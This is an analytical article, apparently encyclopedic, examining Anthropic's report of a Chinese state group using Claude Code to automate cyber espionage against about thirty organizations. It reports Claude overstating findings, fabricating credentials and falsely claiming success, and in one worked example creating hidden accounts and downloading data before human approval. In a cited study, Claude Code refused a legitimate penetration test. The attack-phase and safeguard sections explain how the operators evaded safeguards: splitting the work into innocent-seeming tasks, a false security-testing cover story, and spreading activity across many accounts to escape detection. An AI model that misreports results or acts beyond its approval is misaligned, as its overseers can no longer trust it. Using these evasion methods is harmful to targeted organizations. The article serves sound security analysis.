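# Anthropic's November 2025 report of AI-orchestrated cyber espionage and the doubts about it

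## What Anthropic disclosed, and when

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude, reported that hackers working for the Chinese state had used Claude to automate most of a spying campaign against about thirty organizations. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group). The company said it had detected the campaign in September, closed the accounts behind it and notified the organizations affected. The announcement led to letters from both houses of Congress and a hearing. Security researchers expressed considerable doubt, asking how much of the work the AI had done and how anyone outside the company could tell.

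The hackers used Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets Claude write and run code on a computer. Claude Code makes the model an agent, which chooses and carries out one step after another in a loop with little human input. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects AI models to outside software such as web browsers or network scanners. A company's threat intelligence team works out who is attacking or abusing its systems and how; Anthropic's team investigates misuse of Claude. Such teams often share indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack, such as an internet address or a file fingerprint, that others can look for in their own systems.

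### The August precedent

Anthropic presented the campaign as an escalation from a case it had published eleven weeks earlier, on 27 August. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal, labeled GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal data and then demanded money to keep it private. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude scanned for ways in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen files. It also analyzed victims' financial data to set the ransom, and wrote notes demanding between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. The criminal had given Claude a file of standing instructions that included a cover story about authorized security testing. Anthropic called this way of working "vibe hacking", a term security researchers already used.

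Anthropic's November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), says that in the earlier case "humans remained very much in the loop directing operations". GTG-1002's operators stepped in only occasionally, even though the attack was larger.

The two cases differ less in human involvement than that contrast suggests. In August Anthropic had written that Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions", including which data to take. Jacob Klein, who heads the threat intelligence team, said at the time that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODAloop's summary of an interview with The Verge. In the November case humans kept the final say over what data to copy out, so on that point Claude seems to have had more latitude in the August case. The August criminal may also have got into more organizations, since most of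 GTG-1002's attempts failed. The kind of attacker had clearly changed, from a lone extortionist to a state, and so had the tools, since GTG-1002 had built software around Claude that ran operations against several targets at once. "Escalation" is a fair word for those changes, but less so for the claim that humans had stepped back only in November.

### From detection to correction

Anthropic's automated monitoring detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, and human investigators took over. *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the House Committee on Homeland Security's record of a later hearing, says the detection came within two weeks of the attackers' first confirmed offensive activity. In the ten days after detection, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations "as appropriate" and worked with authorities it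 did not name. It also improved the classifiers that flag cyber misuse and began prototyping an early-warning system for autonomous attacks.

The public heard nothing for about seven more weeks. On 13 November, Anthropic published the full thirteen-page report and a shorter post for general readers, both under the same title.

Anthropic corrected the post within a day. The original said that Claude made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack. On 14 November Anthropic changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second" and noted the error at the foot of the page. The original rate was roughly a thousand times higher. A person couldn't sustain several requests a second by hand, but an ordinary script easily can, so the corrected figure is evidence only of automation. The full report still contains the phrase "physically impossible request rates".

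### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic said that the operation targeted roughly thirty entities in several countries, including major technology corporations, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025), which drew on an interview with Klein, reported as many as four and added that the hackers had in some cases stolen sensitive information. Anthropic named no victims. It told the newspaper that the hackers had not succeeded in breaching the US government, and declined to say whether they had tried.

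Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group "with high confidence". A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington replied that tracing cyberattacks is complex and accused the United States of using cybersecurity to smear China. *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques, uses the more cautious phrase "likely China nexus".

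Anthropic made several different claims that the attack was a first. In the main one, the report says Anthropic believes this was the first documented case of a cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention ...". The report also states, without "we believe", that this was the first documented case in which agentic AI gained access to confirmed high-value targets for intelligence collection. An earlier attack that nobody had written up would not contradict either claim, because both cover only documented cases. The word "largely" rests on Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

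Logan Graham, who leads the Frontier Red Team, the Anthropic group that tests models for dangerous abilities, went further than the company's written claim. He told Congress in December that, as the company understood it, this was the first time that sophisticated state actors were seeking out and using such models. Taken literally, his statement is hard to reconcile with earlier public reports. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the security firm Volexity saw China-backed hackers use language models that summer to pick targets and write phishing emails and malicious software. Google had attributed a similar use of AI against Ukraine to hackers linked to the Russian government. These examples don't contradict Anthropic's written claim, which is about how much of an attack the AI carried out.

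### How the claims changed in the retelling

The number of targets, which Anthropic put at roughly 30, was the detail most badly misreported. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opened by saying that Anthropic's research described the use of Claude "to breach at least 30 different organizations", which counted every target as breached. The outlet's later stories correctly called them targets, but one changed "roughly 30" to "at least 30", and another, *Policymakers grapple with fallout from Chinese AI-enabled hack*, changed it to "more than 30".

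Other accounts described the targets as American. After the December hearing, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organization, wrote of "approximately 30 US targets". His article *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* also repeated "thousands of requests per second", a figure Anthropic had withdrawn a month earlier. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, called the campaign the first known AI-powered cyberattack "against our country". Graham's written statement for the same hearing described the targets as "foreign governments and global companies". Some of those companies may have been American, but nothing Anthropic published supports the claim that all thirty targets were.

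The House Committee on Homeland Security's press release announcing the hearing, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), wrongly presented Anthropic as the victim, describing an autonomous attack "against the U.S. company". The committee's letter to Anthropic of the same day described the incident correctly. The confusion persisted at the hearing, where Representative Morgan Luttrell asked whether the hackers might still be "sleeping inside the program" and Graham had to explain that nobody had infiltrated Anthropic.

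CyberScoop quoted Graham as telling the House that "the proof of concept is there", but the House Committee on Homeland Security's record attributes those words to Josh Brecheen, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired one of the two subcommittees. The misattribution matters a little because it makes a politician's reading of the case look like the company's testimony.

### What Anthropic said the case showed

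Anthropic's main conclusion was that the barriers to sophisticated cyberattacks had "dropped substantially" and would keep dropping. It wrote that, with the right setup, attackers could use agents to do the work of whole teams of experienced hackers, and that groups with less skill and money could now potentially mount attacks on this scale. It acknowledged that it could see only how people used Claude, but thought the pattern probably held for other companies' leading models too.

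The claim about weaker groups is an extrapolation. Anthropic described GTG-1002 as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and in a written statement Graham made the narrower claim that a sophisticated actor willing to go to great lengths could now get "meaningful operational value" from such models. The argument for wider spread rests on the hackers' tools, which were mostly open-source programs that anyone can download. The August extortion case is probably better evidence on this point than the November one, because a single criminal was behind it.

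In the report, Anthropic also addresses why it keeps developing and releasing models if people can misuse them for attacks on this scale. It answers that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it "crucial for cyber defense", and says its own investigators relied heavily on Claude to analyze the data from this case. It advised security teams to try AI for detecting threats, finding vulnerabilities and responding to incidents. Graham sounded less certain in The Wall Street Journal, saying that unless defenders gain a very substantial and permanent advantage, "I'm concerned that we maybe lose this race". Anthropic's answer is a good reason to give defenders such a model, but a much weaker reason to give the same abilities to customers who make the unverified claim that they are security testers, as GTG-1002 did.

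### Congress

On 26 November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asking him to testify. Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) first reported the request. The committee said the case mattered because it showed what a capable state could do with commercially available American AI even when the provider had strong safeguards. It sent similar letters to Google and to Quantum Xchange, an encryption company.

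On 2 December, Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025), a Democrat and a Republican, wrote to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. They asked when Anthropic had told the government, which agencies were involved in the response, and whether the group had targeted US agencies or contractors. They requested answers by 9 January 2026.

Two House subcommittees held the joint hearing on 17 December, and Graham appeared for Anthropic in place of Amodei. Magaziner asked why detection had taken about two weeks. Graham replied that the attackers had hidden where they were connecting from, split the work into pieces that each looked harmless, and deceived the model about the purpose of the work. When asked which part of the Department of Homeland Security had worked with Anthropic, he promised to follow up. He also said he was not familiar with the department's visibility into such incidents.

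He came with requests of his own:

- **Testing.** The government should test models quickly for abilities that bear on national security, and Congress should put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that already does this under voluntary agreements, on a legal footing.
- **Threat sharing.** AI companies and the government need stronger channels for passing on signs of misuse, like those in critical infrastructure sectors.
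- **Help for defenders.** Industry should get capable models into defenders' hands, and the government should identify the infrastructure that most needs protection.
- **Chips.** The United States should keep restricting China's access to advanced AI chips and to the equipment for making them.

The chip request was the most politically contested, since President Trump had just agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China and Democrats on the panel used the case to attack that decision. Graham argued in his written statement that export controls have held back Chinese AI, so the spies "had to use our systems", which allowed Anthropic to see and stop them. With enough chips, he argued, China could train equally capable models with no American safeguards and no American company watching. The weakest part of this argument is the claim that the spies had to use American systems. Graham wrote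 in the same statement that many models already available could soon run such an attack. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group would more sensibly have built something in-house, and she suspected that this one wanted to be seen. If the hackers chose Claude freely, the case provides little evidence of what the controls have achieved.

Lee objected to the emphasis on threat sharing, which several witnesses had endorsed. He argued that sharing helps people coordinate with each other, but attacks at machine speed need defenses that run equally fast. He relied partly on the withdrawn request rate, but his concern does not depend on it.

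LaCasse reported in *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* that the hearing produced no concrete legislative proposals. Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who presided, suggested a bipartisan working group. Asked about quantum computing, Graham repeated the requests on testing, threat sharing and chips in a written answer that the committee printed in 2026.

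## How the operation worked, step by step

Nearly everything the public knows about how the campaign worked comes from Anthropic. Its November report sets out the phases of an attack, and Graham's testimony to Congress in December added some detail. The fullest technical description is in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which three Anthropic staff members published seven months after the report. The paper compares GTG-1002 with hundreds of other users whom Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking.

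### Who did what

Humans chose the targets and built the framework, the software that ran the attacks. The framework gave many copies of Claude Code small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a stolen password worked. It tracked how far each attack had got, combined results from separate sessions and based its next requests on what Claude had found.

Claude carried out the tasks with ordinary security software. Anthropic lists network scanners, password crackers, database attack tools and programs for analyzing compiled code, nearly all open source. The attackers connected these to Claude through MCP servers, small programs that run a tool when the model calls it and return the output. One server ran commands on dedicated testing machines. Others operated a web browser, analyzed code, tested for weaknesses or detected the signal that shows an attack has worked.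 According to Guru and colleagues, Claude Code itself ran on Kali Linux, a free operating system with many security testing tools preinstalled.

The group's own programming therefore mostly connected existing components, and Graham told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. Others can copy this kind of work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the same methods among every class of attacker the company had investigated, and notes that anyone can now download software that reproduces much of the framework.

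Anthropic's November report describes Claude's role in the framework in two ways that are not fully consistent. In one passage, Claude is the "orchestration system" that breaks an attack into tasks for other copies of Claude. In the next, it is an "execution engine" that performs single steps while the attackers' software manages the sequence. Both could be true if Claude divided up the work within a phase and the software moved the attack between phases. The difference affects how the attackers could have deceived Claude. A copy that received one small task may have had no way to recognize an attack, but a copy that planned the whole sequence must have seen all of it, so only a cover story could have misled it.

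### From target to handoff

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. In the first, human operators chose the targets, and Claude contributed almost nothing. After an operator entered a target, the framework set Claude to work on several targets in parallel. Klein said the hackers attacked "literally with the click of a button", in a Wall Street Journal passage reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures and misuse. By then, humans had already built the framework and chosen whom to attack.

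In the reconnaissance phase, Claude cataloged the target's systems, studied how users logged in and noted possible weaknesses, keeping a separate record for each target. It then gave the operators a summary that picked out the most valuable databases. Anthropic's accounts differ on whether a human had to approve the next move. According to Graham's written statement, the operators reviewed the results at this stage and decided what to do. The worked example in the November report shows no human action until Claude had developed and tested a way in. The phases also overlapped. In Anthropic's main example of reconnaissance, Claude mapped the internal network of an organization that the group had already broken into.

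Claude next searched the listed exposed systems for flaws and wrote attack code to suit them. It tested the code by checking whether the target's response confirmed the flaw, then reported the results to an operator, who decided whether to go ahead with the break-in. The group had therefore already sent hostile traffic to the target before a human approved "exploitation".

Once inside, Claude collected credentials (passwords, keys and certificates) from internal services and configuration files. It tried them on other systems and worked out what each one opened. Using stolen credentials to move from one compromised system to others in the same network is called lateral movement. This produced a map of the network and of the access the group now had. The November report describes the human role in two different ways. According to its overview, operators authorized the use of stolen credentials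 for lateral movement. According to its description of this phase, they reviewed the credentials and approved access only to "particularly sensitive systems", which would have left Claude free to enter the rest.

Claude had the most freedom in the data collection phase. It used working credentials to search databases, extract their contents, look for proprietary information and sort what it found by its value as intelligence. It then wrote a summary report, and a human approved the final choice of data for exfiltration, the copying of stolen data out of the victim's network. In Anthropic's worked example, Claude had already created a hidden account so the attackers could return, and had downloaded the results "to local system", before that approval. Anthropic doesn't explain whose system that was. If it belonged to the attackers, the data had left the victim's network before anyone approved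 its removal.

Documentation and handoff is the sixth phase on Anthropic's list, but Claude kept records throughout the operation. They covered the services it discovered, the credentials and data it took, the methods it used and the progress of the attack. The records let one operator take over from another and let the framework resume after an interruption. No human had to approve anything in this phase. Anthropic found evidence suggesting that the group then passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying. If so, banning the Claude accounts could not have ended those intrusions, because a hidden account in a victim's network would still work without Claude. The victims would have had to find and remove such accounts themselves, so Anthropic's notifications to them mattered at least as much as the bans.

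### One intrusion in detail

The June analysis appears to describe a single intrusion, since Guru and colleagues refer to one web server and one victim's cloud environment. They don't name the victim. The public web server had a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a server send requests for them. Internal systems may trust those requests because they come from a familiar machine. Claude exploited the flaw to pass commands into the victim's cloud environment.

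There Claude found administration pages, databases, logging servers and a system for running automated workflows. It took private keys that give access to other machines, and tokens that programs use to prove their identity to one another. Some of the tokens came from AWS Secrets Manager, where Amazon's cloud customers store passwords and keys. Claude used these credentials to move through the environment, and adapted to unexpected infrastructure, such as the victim's system for signing software packages. It then gathered and compressed tens of thousands of proprietary workflow records, along with documents describing the victim's internal architecture. A human directed the final download, which went through the same MCP tools to the attackers' machine.

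Anthropic had probably already described part of this case. The November report mentions the same type of flaw in its worked example, and a successful intrusion in which Claude found databases and workflow platforms. The June analysis adds the kinds of credentials, the cloud service, what the data was and roughly how much there was. It also gives the operator a larger role at the end, directing the download, whereas in the November report the operator approved a list after Claude had downloaded the data. The two versions agree if "local system" meant a machine inside the victim's network where Claude collected the files first. That reading seems more likely, because the June analysis separates gathering the data from removing it.

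The description of the victims also changed. In November Anthropic said the group had broken into organizations including major technology corporations and government agencies. Guru and colleagues write of "government and critical infrastructure targets across multiple countries", but don't say which victims they mean. The difference may be only in wording, since the United States counts information technology, finance and chemicals as critical infrastructure.

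In a study of 832 banned accounts, Anthropic gave GTG-1002 the maximum score of 100 on its own risk scale and called the group the highest-risk actor it had observed. Yet the group used only 30 of the techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK catalog, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users did. Anthropic concluded that the group stood out for how it chained techniques together through an AI agent. The score is weak support for this, because the scale awards points for using agentic tools and for the attacker's technical skill. A better sign that the operation was unusual is that only 54 of the 832 accounts used AI for lateral movement.

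### How the attackers got past the safeguards

The operators misled Claude by giving it tasks that each looked innocent on their own and by claiming that the work was authorized security testing. Graham wrote in a statement printed by the House Committee on Homeland Security that they also spread the work over "many accounts", with separate copies of the model attacking different targets. A check on any one request or account would have covered only part of the campaign.

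This explains the early phases better than the later ones. Security testers scan networks and look for flaws every day, and a model that refused all such requests would be of little use to them. Instantly flagging requests to find weaknesses, as Magaziner suggested at the hearing, would flag honest testers too. But a tester normally needs to show that an intruder could reach sensitive data, and has little reason to collect tens of thousands of records or rank them by their value to a spy. Anthropic has not published the operators' instructions, so outsiders can't judge how innocent those later tasks looked.

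According to Anthropic, the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. Graham wrote that the company had several automated systems looking for suspicious activity, including classifiers and YARA rules, which are commonly used to identify malicious software by searching for set patterns. One of these systems, which he didn't name, raised the alert that led to a human investigation. If the group was detected because its activity was so persistent, a smaller operation might have gone unnoticed for longer.

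The two-week figure for detection comes from Graham's written statement, because the official transcript garbles his spoken version as "Within 2 weeks, the attackers first confirmed offensive activity". The figure excludes any preparation before the first confirmed attack and the ten days of account bans that followed detection, so some accounts could have remained in use more than three weeks after the attacks began.

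In his SANS Institute article, Lee called two weeks a fast response for a campaign so hard to detect, but pointed out that the attackers could keep working during that time. They had time to complete as many as four intrusions.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic announced improved classifiers and an early-warning prototype in November, and it also shared technical traces of the attacks with partners, including other leading AI companies. Guru and colleagues report that by June 2026 Anthropic had added safeguards to its most capable models to block prohibited requests, such as those for mass data theft, as they arrive. Anthropic had also begun to send riskier requests that could serve either attackers or defenders through a Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals keep using the models for such work.

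The verification program addresses the cover story most directly, because claiming to be a security tester should no longer be enough to get help with the riskiest work. Blocking individual requests would help against an openly suspicious task, but less against an attack divided into harmless-looking ones. To catch such an attack, Anthropic needs to recognize a pattern across many steps, and in June it was still developing signals for this.

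Attackers were still using Claude in much the same way after the first round of changes. The cases in the September 2026 report run from December 2025 to August 2026, and in most of the operations AI carried out or coordinated the attack while humans set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. All the hacking cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic reported finding no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, its more heavily protected models. That is encouraging, but it covers only the misuse Anthropic detected.

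### Anthropic's account of its own failure

The November report gives much more detail about what the attackers did than about why Anthropic didn't stop them sooner. It devotes several pages to the six phases and a few sentences to how the attackers deceived Claude. The section on the company's response lists improvements but doesn't identify the faults they were meant to correct.

Anthropic has not said how many accounts the group used, beyond Graham's "many". It also has not disclosed which Claude models the group used, how long the accounts had existed, whether Claude refused any of the requests, or which safeguards missed the activity before one caught it. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether the main weakness was in the model's training, the checks on individual requests or the monitoring of accounts.

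Anthropic has a good reason not to disclose exactly what its monitoring missed, since those details would help the next attacker. That reason hardly applies to the number of accounts, and it doesn't apply to the time before detection, which the company left out of the November report but gave to Congress a month later. The report opens by calling Anthropic's safeguards "generally effective" but gives no figure for how often misuse gets past them.

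## How much of the work the AI did on its own

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but it has not published the calculation or said what it counted. It has also applied the figure to different things. In the November report, Anthropic credited Claude with 80 to 90 percent of "tactical operations" and put human involvement at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". In the shorter post, it said Claude did 80 to 90 percent of "the campaign". Graham said at a congressional hearing that the group had automated 80 to 90 percent of "the work that previously required humans to do" (U.S. Congress, 2025), but in his written statement he applied the figure to "campaign tasks".

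These phrases describe different things. "Tactical operations" leaves out choosing the targets and building the framework, while "the campaign" should include both. Graham's spoken version is about labor saved, and a tool can save labor without deciding anything. For example, a network scanner does in minutes what would take a person days, but that doesn't make it autonomous.

### Working the numbers

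The November report gives times for two worked examples. In the first, Claude spends 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw, breaking in and exploring, while the operator spends 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. In the second, Claude spends 2 to 6 hours copying and sorting a database, and the operator spends 5 to 20 minutes on review. The human share is the human time divided by the total. It is lowest with the shortest review and Claude's longest run, and highest with the longest review and Claude's shortest run. The examples also list each side's actions, which allows a second calculation.

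| What is counted | Claude | Operator | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, break-in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 0.8–14% |
| Time, database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 1.4–14% |
| Listed actions, break-in | 14 | 2 | 12.5% |
| Listed actions, database | 9 | 2 | 18% |

Measured by time, Claude's share is between 86 and 99 percent, and about 95 percent at the midpoints, so Anthropic's figure would be too low. Counting requests would raise Claude's share further, since Claude made thousands of requests and the operators made a few decisions. Only the count of actions gives a human share within Anthropic's range in both examples. It also fits Graham's written statement, which described the remaining 10 to 20 percent as tasks where operators reviewed Claude's output and directed the models. Anthropic probably counted tasks of some kind, although two examples could match by coincidence.

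A count of tasks is a poor measure of autonomy because it gives the decision to break into a government agency the same weight as generating a summary. The count also depends on how finely someone divides the work. Merging a few of Claude's scanning steps into one would raise the share of tasks done by humans without changing what happened.

Anthropic's other measure is the number of human interventions, "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". The company uses "campaign" both for the whole operation and for the attack on a single target. The second meaning fits better here, because operators had to enter each target and approve each break-in. Thirty targets would then require 120 to 180 decisions. The real total was probably lower, since most attempts failed before the later approvals. If 26 targets needed only two decisions each and four needed the full number, the total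 would be about 70, still much more human direction than a reader would infer from "4-6".

Some of the operator's decisions were very brief. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats examples that The Wall Street Journal had reported, including "yes, continue", "don't continue", and a reply telling Claude that something didn't look right and asking if it was sure. That last reply takes seconds to type, but the operator has to know enough about hacking to see that the result is wrong.

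### What the speed of the attack can show

Anthropic says it inferred Claude's share of the work from the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and "activity patterns". It wrote that the tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". The corrected figure for the group's peak rate is several requests a second.

That rate is evidence of automation, but it doesn't show who chose the next step. Thirty copies of Claude, each making one request every ten seconds, would make three requests a second whether Claude was planning the attack or supplying the details for a fixed procedure. Anthropic itself wrote that the attackers' software managed the move from one phase to the next.

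Anthropic also notes that Claude took in far more data than it wrote, and concludes that Claude was analyzing stolen information rather than writing explanations for people. The same imbalance would appear if Claude had read long scanner results and written short summaries for an operator, which Anthropic says it also did.

Records of Claude's actions inside a victim's network would show much more about its autonomy than its request rate does. In their June 2026 paper, Anthropic's staff described Claude adapting to unexpected systems, which a fixed script could not easily have done. Anthropic has the records of those actions, but outsiders have only its descriptions.

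The group's working hours also bear on how much the AI did on its own. Klein told CyberScoop that the hackers mostly worked "9am to 6pm like a standard bureaucrat" and took weekends off, and Graham told Congress that they observed lunch breaks. Anthropic offered these habits as evidence that the group was Chinese. But software that needed only an occasional approval could have run all night. The operators may have had to supervise it closely, or Anthropic may have been describing only the hours when people were typing. Runs of one to six hours, as in the two examples, would fit into a working day. The schedule therefore suggests that the agent could work alone for an afternoon, but it is not evidence that the group left it running for days.

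### The work outside the percentage

Klein described the AI's role with more restraint than the November report did. He called the operation the most autonomous misuse Anthropic had seen, but told CyberScoop that "the hardest part of this entire system was building this framework", and that humans had built it. He also said that Claude did not start testing a target's systems until a person had reviewed its list of them. CyberScoop counted at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram at which a human checked Claude's output or sent Claude back to do more work.

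Anthropic has not disclosed how long the framework took to build. Suppose one programmer spent a month on it, or about 160 hours. If all thirty targets took the longest times in both worked examples, Claude would have worked for 300 hours and the operators for 15. Humans would then account for 37 percent of the total time. The month is a guess, and the group could spread those hours over later campaigns by reusing the framework. But Claude's share of the work in this first campaign depends heavily on whether the count includes building the framework.

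Klein estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken "a team of about 10 folks". In his written statement, Graham called this a preliminary estimate and described a ten-person team under one human operator. He then used the 80 to 90 percent figure to illustrate the same point. The two numbers may not be independent, since replacing ten people with one saves 90 percent of the labor. Neither man said whether the hypothetical team would have had the automated tools that professional hackers normally use.

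Klein said that an operator could "scale themselves fairly dramatically" but that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". This describes a skilled person who can attack many targets at once. It is easier to defend than the percentage because nobody has to decide what fraction of an attack an approval represents.

### False results

Claude gave its operators a lot of wrong information. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Graham added that Claude sometimes reported success when it had failed.

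Anthropic's texts differ on how often Claude reported false results. According to the full report, Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". The post for general readers says only that Claude "occasionally hallucinated credentials" or passed off public information as secret. Graham wrote in his statement that the models "frequently hallucinated", using the term for both false credentials and false claims of success. Anthropic has published no error rate.

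The attackers therefore had to check everything. Anthropic wrote of "careful validation of all claimed results", and Graham said the extra time limited the operation's effectiveness. But in the worked examples, an operator has 5 to 20 minutes to review up to six hours of work on a stolen database, which is too little time to check all of it carefully. Software could have done some of the checking, such as testing whether a password opens a system, but recognizing that a supposedly secret document is already public takes knowledge of the subject. Either the operators checked less than Anthropic suggests, or the examples leave out some of their work.

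Graham also listed the need for a human at several points as a limitation. He explained that the models "still requested approval" before going on, but they may have done so because their operators told them to. The approval points show that humans kept control, but not whether Claude could have continued alone.

### Why Claude would obey

Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much cooperation from a model. In remarks to Ars Technica, repeated in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, he asked why models gave these hackers what they wanted 90 percent of the time while everyone else got "ass-kissing, stonewalling, and acid trips". Tentler mistook the share of the work Claude did for the rate at which it obeyed. Claude could have refused many requests and still done most of the work that was completed.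 His question is still reasonable, and an experiment published a month later answers much of it.

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for security flaws in a university's computer science networks of about 8,000 machines. They gave the same task to several AI agents, including their own framework, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns work to other copies and a separate module checks their findings. The comparison covered up to ten hours of work, and scores depended on how serious each flaw was and how hard it was to find and exploit.

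Claude Code, running on the model Claude Sonnet 4, refused the task and found nothing. ARTEMIS used the same model for its hands-on work and met no refusals. Lin and colleagues attributed the difference to the surrounding software and the instructions. Their test was legitimate, so it didn't measure how well Claude detects a lie, but it does show that a user of plain Claude Code and a user with a purpose-built framework could have had very different experiences of the same model, which is roughly the gap that puzzled Tentler.

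The study also shows that it was wrong to doubt, as a general matter, that agents could manage long attacks in late 2025. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours while a researcher watched, ready to stop it. Judged on its first ten hours, its better version came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Some researchers had told reporters that agents could not yet complete many-step tasks without human input. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, similarly argued in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that linking the phases of a complex attack without human checks remained difficult. She thought the case looked more like "advanced automation than true autonomy".

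The agents' errors, however, look much like the ones Anthropic described. The better version of ARTEMIS submitted 11 findings, of which 82 percent were valid. A version running on OpenAI's GPT-5 also submitted 11, of which 55 percent were valid. Eight of the ten humans made no invalid submissions. In one case, ARTEMIS reported logging in with a default password when the system had only sent it back to the login page. It made such mistakes despite having a module to catch them.

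The researchers also tested whether hints would help ARTEMIS find four flaws that people had found and it had missed. Given hints of varying detail, the GPT-5 version found each flaw at least once. Its main difficulty was noticing what to look for, which a short hint from an expert could fix. If Claude had the same weakness, the operators' few minutes of direction may have contributed much more to the result than the time suggests.

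The test was easier than a real attack in one important way, because the university's IT staff knew about it and let through suspicious actions they would otherwise have blocked. The sample was also too small for statistical tests. The agents were looking for flaws to report, so the study offers little evidence about the later work of sorting stolen data for a spy agency.

Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who testified alongside Graham, told Congress that the Stanford agent had beaten nine of ten testers "at a fraction of the cost". The version that did so cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 the researchers give for a professional. A version that cost $18 an hour beat only half of the testers, and 55 percent of its findings were valid.

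### Whether anything was new

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the attackers "aren't inventing something new" and that defenders could already detect the techniques Anthropic described. Anthropic agrees with him about the techniques, but they disagree about whether it matters that an AI was running them. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, told Live Science that the attacks were "trivial" and that the frightening part was how far the AI coordinated them by itself. Coates made much the same argument to Congress.

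But automatic coordination was not entirely new either. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* noted that ready-made software for running security tools through MCP was easy to find. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* cited Hexstrike, which lets AI agents operate more than 150 such tools, but added that such programs still needed a lot of human work and expertise. Anthropic's case would then be new because a state used such a system successfully against real targets, which is a smaller claim than a "fundamental shift" in how advanced attackers use AI.

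Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote that outsiders still could not tell where AI had sped up the work and where ordinary security tools would have done just as well. Anthropic has not answered this. It compares Claude with a team of humans, but never with a human team that has good scanners and scripts.

The Stanford results give a partial answer, because the professionals had the usual tools too. The simpler agents mostly reported what a scanner would find. ARTEMIS exploited harder flaws and could investigate several leads at once, running up to eight copies in parallel. One human tester, by contrast, noticed a vulnerable server and never went back to it. So AI can add something to standard tools, but how much depends on the software around the model, which fits Klein's remark that the framework was the hardest part.

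Critics also cited the low success rate. The hackers got into as many as four of about thirty organizations, or about 13 percent. This is a fair objection to any suggestion that Claude was a formidable hacker, but a weak objection to the claim that it worked autonomously, since an agent can work alone and still fail. The rate is also not necessarily bad for the attacker. Even if every target had required the longest review times in Anthropic's examples, the operators would have spent under four hours on review per successful intrusion. Anthropic gave no success rate for human spies against similar targets, and its account bans may have cut some attempts short.

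Tim Mitchell, a researcher at the security company Sophos, accepted Beaumont's point about technique but drew a different conclusion. He told TechRadar that defenders had nothing new to defend against but much less time to respond. A year later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described attacks in very similar terms. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported on 24 November that the agency had seen a marked increase since September in attacks using agent frameworks originally built for security testing. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and their tools gave them no abilities that a typical attacker lacked. But the frameworks worked faster than people, searched exhaustively, learned at once from failures and cost little to run. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, and the agency said ordinary good practice would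 have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

This supports Beaumont on the techniques and Mitchell on the speed. It can't confirm Anthropic's percentage, because the NCSC was describing other attackers who used newer models, and it gave no estimate of how much the AI did. The models have also improved a great deal since GTG-1002 used Claude. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. On 1 December, the NCSC told organizations to reassess their risk after two models solved the hardest hacking exercise that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, a result covered in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

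## What outsiders could check

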